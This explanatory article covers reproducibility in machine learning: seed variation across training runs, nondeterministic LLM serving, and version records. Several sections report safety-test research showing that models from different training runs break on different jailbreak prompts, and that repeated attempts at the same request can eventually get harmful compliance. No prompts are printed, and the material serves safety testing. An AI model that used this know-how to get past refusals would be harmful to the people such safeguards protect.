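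Comparing training runs can detect underspecification, which makes some runs fail where others succeed, but it can't reveal a mistake that every run learns from biased data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on such photographs can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Every run on those photographs would tend to learn the same mistake.

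D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests to compare training runs. These tests measure performance on inputs designed to differ from the training data in a known way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They tested all 50 on the ordinary test images and on versions that a program had degraded.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
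|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

On ordinary images, the 50 runs were practically equal. On pixelated images, a standard deviation of 2.4 points means that the best and worst of 50 runs would typically score about 25% and 14%, if the scores follow a bell curve. Luck cannot explain so large a spread. The test has 50,000 images, and if every run had the same 19.7% chance on each image, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be

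√(0.197 × 0.803 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.0018

or 0.18 percentage points. The measured spread is 13 times as large, so some of the models really are better than others at recognizing pixelated objects. Their scores on ordinary images gave almost no indication of which ones.

Training on more data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger network 30 times from one set of pretrained weights. The resulting models averaged 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On images with changed contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A developer who has stress-tested one of these models therefore has to repeat the stress test after retraining, even if the ordinary test score has not changed.

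Medical imaging studies show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Ten eye-image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage varied more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that accounted for this found that chance alone would produce the difference with a probability of 0.7%. For classifiers of skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues looked for excess variation in four skin types and found it in one, where chance alone would produce the result with a probability of 3%. That is weak evidence given that they tested four skin types, and they describe it as exploratory.

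### Refusals in language models

Language models are trained in several stages, each with its own randomness. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, often in several steps known as post-training, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90 with human judgements. But they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

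Safety behaviour can also vary between seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave every model 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled, as judged by an automatic evaluator. Fine-tuning raised the average share in all four combinations. The seed had the largest effect on a Llama model with one billion parameters, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over the data, a difference of about 40 requests.

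The seed may not have caused that whole difference. Fraser and colleagues give the range while discussing tests at a temperature of 0.7, at which a model chooses words partly at random, so even the same model's score changes from test to test. Randomness in the answers alone would normally spread five scores over at most about 4.6 points, so the seed probably contributed. But this was the most extreme of many cases, and the typical effect is smaller. On average, the Llama models gave more harmful answers at the higher temperature, but whatever caused the spread, the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had fine-tuned only one model could have concluded the opposite.

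A model's average score also does not show which harmful requests it will answer. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training to refuse. They took 25 collections of pretraining data, which they call recipes, with three pretrained one-billion-parameter models for each. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. Every model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

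Chang and colleagues then correlated these rates for each pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues therefore divided each correlation by a measure of how reliable the estimates were. If both models' estimates had a reliability of 0.9, for instance, a measured correlation of 0.73 would become 0.73 ÷ 0.9 = 0.81.

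The average correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Changing the pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation much more than also changing the data did. The pattern was similar for individual prompts. Among prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, a second model did the same on 75.0% if it came from the same pretraining run, 60.9% if it came from a different run on the same data, and 58.7% if it was trained on different data.

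A model's overall failure rate depended more on the data, which accounted for about 49% of the variation between models (uncertainty range 12% to 70%). Even so, a single model did not reliably represent its recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the comparison based on all the recipes' models 23.4% of the time.

Two further pretraining runs reused the seed of an earlier one, so all three had the same starting weights and data order. Only hardware, software and the ordinary nondeterminism of GPUs could make their results differ. Models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and a single run. Models that shared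 only the starting weights, or only the data order, agreed no more closely than models that shared neither. This would be expected if training is unstable, because rounding differences are enough to make two runs diverge.

The automatic judge is the weakest part of the study. It missed many refusals, putting the average failure rate at 53% when an audit suggested about 28%. It could also have exaggerated the main result, since models from the same run tend to write similar answers, which would lead to the same judging errors. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers by hand. Models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely, by 0.156 on the correlation scale (uncertainty range 0.036 to 0.294). This supports the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

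The other limit is model size. Chang and colleagues found similar gaps in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but they tested nothing larger than one billion, and most widely used language models are much larger. Repeated pretraining soon takes a lot of compute. Another study, which they cite, used about 15,000 GPU-hours to train each of ten models with seven billion parameters.

There is some evidence that larger models differ less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five pretraining seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, by measuring the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of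 them were getting better at prediction. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. But predictions of rare words ended up further apart than they had been before training. Larger models may therefore agree well on ordinary text and still differ on unusual inputs, such as most jailbreaks, but the models in this study are too small to settle that by extrapolation.

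### Which variation is harmless

Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs has no practical importance, because it comes from the limited size of the test set and not from differences in model quality. Jordan trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. To test whether a developer could get a better model by training many times and keeping the best run, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The run with the highest score on one half did no better than average on the other, and the top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

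This happens because a run's errors on different images are nearly independent. For one pair of test images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run behaves almost as if it tossed a differently weighted coin for every image. Over 10,000 images most of the luck cancels out, but the total number correct still varies a little between runs.

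Jordan calculates how much variation this luck should cause and subtracts it. If a share e of the runs gets an image wrong, that image contributes e × (1 − e) ÷ n² to the variance of the accuracy, where n is the number of images. Added up over the whole test set, these contributions predict a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149. Variances subtract, so the real difference in quality between runs has a standard deviation of about

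√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034

percentage points. Jordan's own estimate, from unrounded numbers, is 0.033.

The argument undermines any claim that one seed is better than another because it scored a few tenths of a point higher on the same test. It probably also applies to the accuracy spreads in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. Jordan shows that, for problems with two classes, luck on the test set should produce a variance in accuracy of about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be √(0.10 ÷ 20,000), or 0.22 percentage points, and Summers and Dinneen measured 0.21 to 0.26. Their images had ten classes, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that little of the spread came from real differences in quality.

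Equally accurate models still fail on different images because their errors are independent, and Jordan's networks disagreed on about 5% of images. Whether this is harmless depends on what people use the answers for. A company that sorts millions of holiday photographs will get about the same number right with any seed, but a patient has good reason to care which run the hospital uses if one classes their X-ray as urgent and another as routine.

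Jordan also found two situations in which the runs really differ in quality. The first is a change in the type of input, as in the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test images and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. The second is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task, and the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. In the second case, training several times and keeping the best model would have been worthwhile.

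Refusal tests seem to be among these exceptions. If models from the same recipe in Chang and colleagues' study differed only by independent chance on each of the 3,212 prompts, their failure rates would have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 ÷ √3,212, or 0.9 percentage points. But a model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, so some models really were easier to break than others.

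### How many runs to train

The number of runs needed depends on what a developer wants to estimate. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With one model per recipe, Chang and colleagues' estimate of the average failure rate had a typical error of 3.44 points, and with three pretraining runs the error fell to 3.44 ÷ √3 = 1.99 points.

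Estimating the spread itself is harder. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives the range in which the true standard deviation probably lies. For a measured standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the 95% ranges are as follows.

| Number of runs | Range for the true standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
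| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

Three training runs show that behaviour varies but give almost no information about how much. Five runs, the number Fraser and colleagues used, can show that the seed may matter but are too few to estimate the spread to within a factor of two. Around 20 runs give a usable estimate, and going from 50 to 100 improves it only slightly.

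The range between the highest and lowest scores is a less reliable measure, because it tends to widen as runs are added. If scores are normally distributed, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.5 with fifty. A reader comparing ranges from two studies therefore needs to know how many runs each study had.

The arithmetic of failure-free tests also applies to training runs. If one run in ten produces a model with a serious fault, a developer who does five runs has a 59% chance of never seeing the fault, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

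Disagreement takes far fewer training runs to estimate, because every test input provides an observation. Two runs can be enough if the test set is large. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained, pairs disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary test images. This figure varied by only about 0.1 points from pair to pair, so almost any two copies would have given the same estimate. But the estimate holds only for inputs like those in the test set. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of the same models disagreed 50.9% of the time.

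The repeated runs should also start from the stage of training that the developer expects to repeat later. If only a language model's fine-tuning will change, repeating the fine-tuning is enough. If the developer plans to pretrain again, repeating only the later stages would badly underestimate the change, as the correlations of 0.984 and 0.811 show. Within a stage, the developer doesn't need to test each source of randomness separately, because in a long training run any one of them produces nearly the full spread.

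## Getting the same answer from a deployed model

A deployed model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights have not changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most programs that run language models choose words partly at random. The rest comes from how the server processes requests, and it remains after an operator turns off the random choice of words.

### Deliberate randomness

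At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next. The serving program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a step called sampling. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is:

probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs treat it as greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score.

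Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, and that models solve more maths problems when a program samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. An operator who wants sampled answers to be repeatable can fix the seed of the random draws. A fixed seed or a temperature of 0 should give the same answer every time, but only if the model's scores are also the same each time.

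### How other users' requests change an answer

Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that a deployed model can answer the same request differently at temperature 0 mainly because the other requests on the server vary. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice, but each user controls only one request in the set. Engineers often attribute the differences to processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab argued that this explanation is mostly wrong for a deployed model, because the forward pass normally doesn't add numbers in the order the cores finish.

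A server processes requests in batches so that it can read the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. The batch size varies with the load. A large batch has enough separate sums for every core to compute whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and adds the subtotals, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab computed a row of numbers by itself and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the two versions differed by up to 1,669. Each number was a sum of 4,096 products, which were as large as a million.

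A rounding difference changes the answer only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 2.6 million choices by three models with three to eight billion parameters. In about 1% of the choices, the top two scores were within 0.1, which makes the first token at most about 11% more probable than the second. In about 1 in 10,000, they were within 0.001. But a long answer contains many choices, so if rounding changes one token in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of changing somewhere. Everything after that point can also change, because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones.

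Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B. It requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different ones, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, in giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab used code that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

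A model's answers can vary even without changes in server load. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent one request at a time to an NVIDIA H100 chip and got different answers to the same prompt. The cause was the default attention code in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and turning that code off made every repetition identical. In one case, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th token, which reversed the order of the top two candidates. This was the smallest change possible, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in the model's 16-bit format. Before trying to remove the effects of load, an operator should therefore check that repeating a single request on an idle server gives the same result.

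Batch shape can affect a model's function calls as well as its wording. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that each required it to call a function in another program. Changing the shape of the batch changed the function call for two of the requests.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only three operations to make a model batch-invariant on a single GPU, because the others in a typical language model do not add numbers in an order that depends on the batch.

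The simplest is RMSNorm, which uses the sum of the squares of the numbers representing each token to rescale them so that their typical size stays constant. The batch-invariant version always computes each token's sum on one core. When there are few tokens, some cores are idle, but the operation finishes quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication involves many more sums. Libraries divide the output into tiles and choose the tile size and chip instruction according to the batch size. Using one configuration for every batch keeps the order of addition the same. In tests by Thinking Machines Lab, this was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library, and the slowdown was greater for very small batches.

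Attention is harder to make reproducible because its sums run over earlier tokens, which the server may process in pieces. The server caches the keys and values of those tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose the cache holds 80 tokens, 48 new ones arrive, and the program works in blocks of 32. Processing the two groups separately takes three blocks for the first and two for the second, while processing all 128 tokens together takes four, so the additions are grouped differently. The server can avoid this difference by adding the new keys and values to the cache first, then processing them all together.

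The sums in attention also have to be split, because generating one token at a time would otherwise leave cores idle. Programs usually divide the entries evenly into as many pieces as are needed to keep the cores busy. A program might split 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 at one load and two pieces of 500 at another. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. The 1,000 entries are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whether four cores process one piece each or one core processes all four.

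### The price of batch invariance

The first batch-invariant code was slow. Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU. vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 26 seconds with its standard settings and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant code. An improvement to attention reduced the 55 seconds to 42, which is still about 60% longer than with the standard settings.

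Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely because it depends on the program, the chip and the load. Zhang and colleagues found that batch-invariant code in SGLang, another serving program, took 10% to 33% longer. In Qi and colleagues' tests, vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such code can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%.

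This slowdown affects everyone who shares the server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but all 11 had to run through the slower code, so output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates text with the fast code, checks it against a repeatable calculation only for requests that need a repeatable answer, and goes back when the two disagree.

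Another way to avoid slow code is to keep the batch the same shape. Qi and colleagues pad prompts to standard widths and process a fixed number of requests together, so the ordinary code adds everything in the same order. In vLLM, this took only 5.4% to 6.9% longer than standard serving. The answers may still change if the operator changes the batch size.

The most recent results suggest that full batch invariance need not take much more time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observes that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary when a serving program picks different routines for different batches. It fixes only the few values that determine this choice. On large models spread over several GPUs, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own deterministic modes. Detent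 must be tuned for each load before deployment to achieve its figures. If other groups confirm them, speed will be a weak reason for accepting answers that depend on how busy the server is.

### Changing the number or type of GPU

Batch invariance does not help when an operator moves a model from one GPU to four, because the GPUs then share each large matrix multiplication and add up different subtotals. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by sampling answers to the same competition maths problems, with a fixed seed, in 12 configurations combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes.

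| Calculation (Qwen model, eight billion parameters) | Average number of different answers in 12 configurations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.00 |
| Batch-invariant | 7.87 |
| Batch-invariant, with additions in a fixed tree | 1 |

Batch-invariant code gave one answer for all batch sizes on one GPU and another on two, but the answers still varied with batch size on four and eight GPUs, with up to three answers on each. This explains the middle figure, since it allows up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 different answers. Batch size probably doesn't affect the answer on two GPUs because there are only two subtotals to add, and a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic, but the order can matter when there are four subtotals.

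Changing only the number of GPUs moved the model's accuracy on these problems by more than 4%. The test has 30 problems, so the change amounts to little more than one problem, but it is enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. Dividing a model by layers is safer, because each GPU passes its finished results to the next. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results when a model's layers were on one, two or four GPUs.

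Getting the same answer on different types of GPU is harder. NVIDIA's circuits for fast matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, round intermediate results in ways that vary between generations and that NVIDIA does not document. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of questions, using the same software on three generations of NVIDIA chips. At temperature 0, between 31% and 100% of the questions got different answers on at least two of the chips, depending on the model and the set.

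LayerCast, an earlier method, does the calculations in a 32-bit format, which makes the rounding differences much smaller. It reduced the disagreement to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues made the order of addition depend only on the size of the matrices. They also avoided the tensor cores and used ordinary arithmetic instructions, which follow a published standard to the last bit. The matrix multiplications then gave identical bits on all three chips. Every answer also matched in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other combination, the answer to one question (0.08%) differed because the attention code still varied between chips. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Cooper and colleagues tested it only on single NVIDIA GPUs.

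*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) also aims for the same answers on different chips, by reducing rounding errors while keeping each chip's own code. The near-ties that Cooper and colleagues counted show that ten times less rounding error gives about ten times fewer changed tokens, but never guarantees none. This may be good enough for a customer-service system, but not for an auditor who wants to compare outputs bit for bit.

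Some differences that seem to come from hardware are caused by the prompt. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so it changes if a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone made up to 37.6% of answers differ between GPUs when they would otherwise have matched. They solved the problem by keeping the date constant.

### Compression, software updates and integer arithmetic

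Operators often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory and time. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.48 becomes 0.5. Nearly every weight changes this way, and the changes are far larger than rounding differences in the last digit, so fixing the order of addition cannot make the compressed model match the original. The compressed model therefore counts as a new version for validation.

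A compressed model can still give the same output from run to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports identical bits from repeated runs on unmodified serving software, as long as the GPU model, the software, the compression format and its code, and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues' method for handling different numbers of GPUs does not yet cover compressed weights.

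Software updates have no comparable remedy, because even batch-invariant code is guaranteed to give the same result only within one set of versions. Qi and colleagues' guarantee covers a single deployment with fixed hardware, software and settings. As with training, an operator who needs the old results has to keep the old software, or at least compare the old and new versions on a set of saved requests before switching.

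Integer arithmetic would remove much of this dependence. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes a program that converts a model's weights to integers once and then runs the model without floating-point numbers. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the same output, bit for bit, on an Apple processor and an AMD one, which have different instruction sets. Karim also split a 106-billion-parameter model across three machines and got the same output as on one.

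The evidence for matching results across ordinary processors and GPUs is weaker, since it covers only a single matrix multiplication, not a whole model. Karim claims no gain in speed over floating-point programs. The conversion also changes the model slightly. In a test of 512 positions, the integer version chose the same token as the floating-point version at 509, and the other three were near-ties. Anyone who has validated the original would therefore need to test the integer version before relying on it, but could then move it between processors with much less risk. These are a company's own results, and outsiders have not yet reproduced them.

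### Faults in the service around the model

All the differences described so far come from rounding. A provider can also change a model's behaviour much more drastically without changing its weights. This happened to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a drop in answer quality to three separate faults in the systems that served the model.

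The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, including 16% of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that put odd characters or broken code into some answers. The third affected the choice of tokens. Before sampling, a program often discards all but the most probable tokens, and Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it was faster. On Google's TPU chips, a hidden error sometimes made this method return the wrong tokens, depending on unrelated details such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. As a result, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

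These faults were hard to find. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reported at the time that one of them lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests and released changes to a small group of users first, but its tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited how far engineers could examine the failed conversations. Anthropic served the model on three types of chip, so users did not all have the same problems. It later switched to the exact method for choosing tokens, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

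A customer who had validated Claude in July could not have known from the model's name that its behaviour had changed. Some providers offer a little more information. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI returns a code with its answers that helps users notice changes in the system behind them, but promises only that answers will be "mostly consistent".

Customers can also check for faults themselves by sending the same test prompts every day. If a fault spoils 16% of requests at random, 18 prompts give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, but if it spoils only 1%, the same chance takes 299 prompts. These figures assume that the customer can recognize a spoiled answer. With repeatable serving this would be possible, because any difference from the saved answer would mean that something had changed. With ordinary serving, the customer has to distinguish a fault from the usual variation,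 which takes more prompts and a way to score the answers.

### Refusals that change between attempts

Variation between answers matters most in safety tests, which often give a model each harmful request only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested how much the result depends on that one attempt. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five seeds at each. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five answers at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

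| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

At temperature 0 the seed has no effect, so the changes in the first row must come from the server's arithmetic or the judge, and both contributed. Llama returned five identical texts for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge ran with sampling switched on, and it gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen 2.5 requests for which all five texts were identical. At least nine of that model's 81 changes therefore came from the judge alone.

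Many of the changes were also less serious than a switch from refusal to full compliance. Across all 20 attempts, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average. If partial answers count as refusals, the figure falls to 11.4%. In a closer analysis of Llama, responses were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied for requests about self-harm.

One attempt per request is still a reasonable way to estimate a model's average refusal rate. Even if a model complied with a fifth of the 876 requests half the time and always responded the same way to the rest, chance would typically move its overall score by about 0.8 percentage points. One attempt is much less reliable for judging how a model responds to an individual request. For Llama, it matched the majority of five attempts 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends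 more attempts at higher temperatures, for instance three at 0.3 and at least five at 0.7 or 1.

The majority answer is the wrong standard, however, if a user can keep trying. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 20 attempts on average, nearly every majority vote will be a refusal. A test with five attempts would miss the problem 77% of the time, and a test needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it. A user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the harmful answer. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For about two-thirds of those 454, a user would need five attempts or fewer on average. A safety test should therefore run the model at the temperature people will use and make as many attempts as a determined user might.

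### The case against deterministic answers

Joshi and colleagues argue that trying to make language models deterministic is a mistake, because a model defines probabilities over many possible answers and a single fixed answer hides most of them. Tests that check only this answer can miss rare but dangerous outputs, and they can overstate how reliable the model is when users rephrase a question. Fixed answers also help attackers, because a jailbreak that works once will work every time. They would rather have stable probabilities and stable meaning than identical bits, although they accept that identical bits are valuable for debugging, checking updates and some audits.

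They are right to criticise testing a model only at temperature 0, but repeatable serving does not require that setting. If each request has its own random-number generator, as in *CoRun*, a tester can use 1,000 seeds to get 1,000 different answers and later reproduce any one of them. Zhang and colleagues' answers matched in all 12 configurations even though the model was sampling. With repeatable serving, an engineer can sample many answers to see the range of a model's behaviour, then reproduce the one in 1,000 that was dangerous and check whether a change has fixed the problem.

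The accidental variation on a busy server is no substitute for sampling either. Rounding differences change a token only when two candidates are almost tied, so they never reveal an answer with a probability of 1%. A tester who sends the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 learns where the near-ties are, but very little about what the model would do at temperature 1.

Jailbreaks are a stronger objection to fixed answers, because an attacker can share a working prompt knowing that it will work for others until the provider changes something. But the provider can also reproduce the attack from a single report, and random answers don't protect against a user who is willing to retry the prompt.

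## Recording a version so that it can be rebuilt and restored

An operator needs an exact description of each version to restore an old behaviour or find out which version gave a faulty answer. For ordinary software, a commit is usually enough to rebuild the same program. A commit is a saved state of the program's source code, with an identifier that changes if any file changes.

Much of what determines a machine-learning system's behaviour lies outside the code, so a commit alone does not identify the system. The same training program produces different models from March's data and April's. Even with identical weights, two services can behave differently if their operators give the model different instructions.

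### What the record contains

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency and draft replies. The clinic started from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tuned it on old messages that nurses labelled. Every request begins with a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions from the clinic. The model can look up free appointments by calling a tool, which is a function in another program.

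The system also searches the clinic's guidelines through a retrieval index. The index stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can find the passages closest to a patient's message. After each conversation, the system saves notes about the patient as its memory. A separate filter blocks replies that recommend a dose.

A complete record for one version of this invented system could look like this, with the hashes shortened.

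| Item | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Triage 14, approved by J. Ortiz on 2 April 2026 | Two teams mean different systems by "the April version" |
| Data snapshot | 48,210 messages copied on 3 March; hash 7c1e… | Nurses correct the live database, and a later rebuild uses different data |
| Labelling rules | Rules 6: new chest pain is always urgent | Nurses label new messages by another rule, and the model learns from contradictory examples |
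| Code | Commit a41f9d2, with no unsaved changes | An engineer rebuilds with a later program that cuts long messages short |
| Software image (a saved copy of the operating system and libraries) | Hash 03bd… | A library update splits text into different tokens, so the same weights get different input |
| Hardware | Training on eight H100 chips, serving on one | A repeated run gives different weights, and nobody can tell whether the chips are the reason |
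| Seeds | Data order 12, dropout 13 | A repeated run uses the messages in another order |
| Weights | Starting weights e55a…, finished weights 91f0… | Someone loads the wrong one of two files named "final" |
| Compression | 8 bits per weight; compressed file 2d7b… | The clinic tests the original model but serves the compressed one |
| System prompt and sampling | Prompt hash c803…; temperature 0 | Someone deletes the sentence about emergencies, and the weights still match |
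| Tools | Appointment lookup 2.3; dates as year-month-day | An update swaps day and month, and the model offers the wrong date |
| Retrieval index | 1,904 passages from 1 March; embedding model E2; hash 6ae4… | The old version quotes guidelines that the clinic issued later |
| Stored memory | Copy from 2 April, 06:00; note format 3; hash b219… | Engineers cannot reproduce a bad reply because the patient's notes have changed |
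| Safety filter | Filter 1.8; blocks scores above 0.7 | Someone lowers the limit, and staff think the model has become more cautious |
| Test results | 2,000 messages with answers and scores; hash f47c… | Nobody can check whether a restored version behaves as before |

The clinic cannot recover a lost file from its hash, so it has to keep the files as well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar record for each run, containing the seed and hashes of the data, starting weights and finished weights. The clinic can also hash the whole record and use the result as the version's identifier. Unlike a commit hash, that identifier changes whenever anyone changes the prompt or the filter.

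The retrieval index depends on a second model, which must compute the embeddings of both the passages and the question for a search to work. The provider can shut that model down. AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements* gives 14 January 2026 as the shutdown date for Google's text-embedding-004. A customer with an index built on that model would have to recompute every embedding with another one, and searches could then return different passages.

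Memory is harder to record because it changes with every conversation, so the clinic cannot use a copy made at release to explain a reply from three weeks later. To do that, it has to log the version's identifier with each request, together with the notes, passages and tool results that the model received.

### Restoring and rebuilding

Restoring a model means loading its saved weights, while rebuilding it means training it again from the recorded inputs. Restoring is the dependable way to recover a model's behaviour, because copying a file does not change it, and comparing hashes quickly confirms that the copy matches the original. Storing a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes 16 gigabytes, which costs very little.

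A model can be rebuilt exactly only if the record is complete and the training is deterministic. A small omission from the record or a small amount of nondeterminism can produce a different model. Chang and colleagues, for example, got a different model when they repeated a pretraining run with the same data and seed.

The old weights have to be restored along with the rest of the old version. If the clinic loads last month's weights with this month's system prompt, it gets a combination that nobody has tested. Reproducing the old answers exactly may also require the old serving software and the same type of chip.

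Rebuilding is still the only option if every copy of the weights is lost. It also lets an auditor check how the developer made the model, and it lets the developer correct a mistake in the training data, whereas restoring the model would bring the mistake back. The corrected model then needs its own tests.

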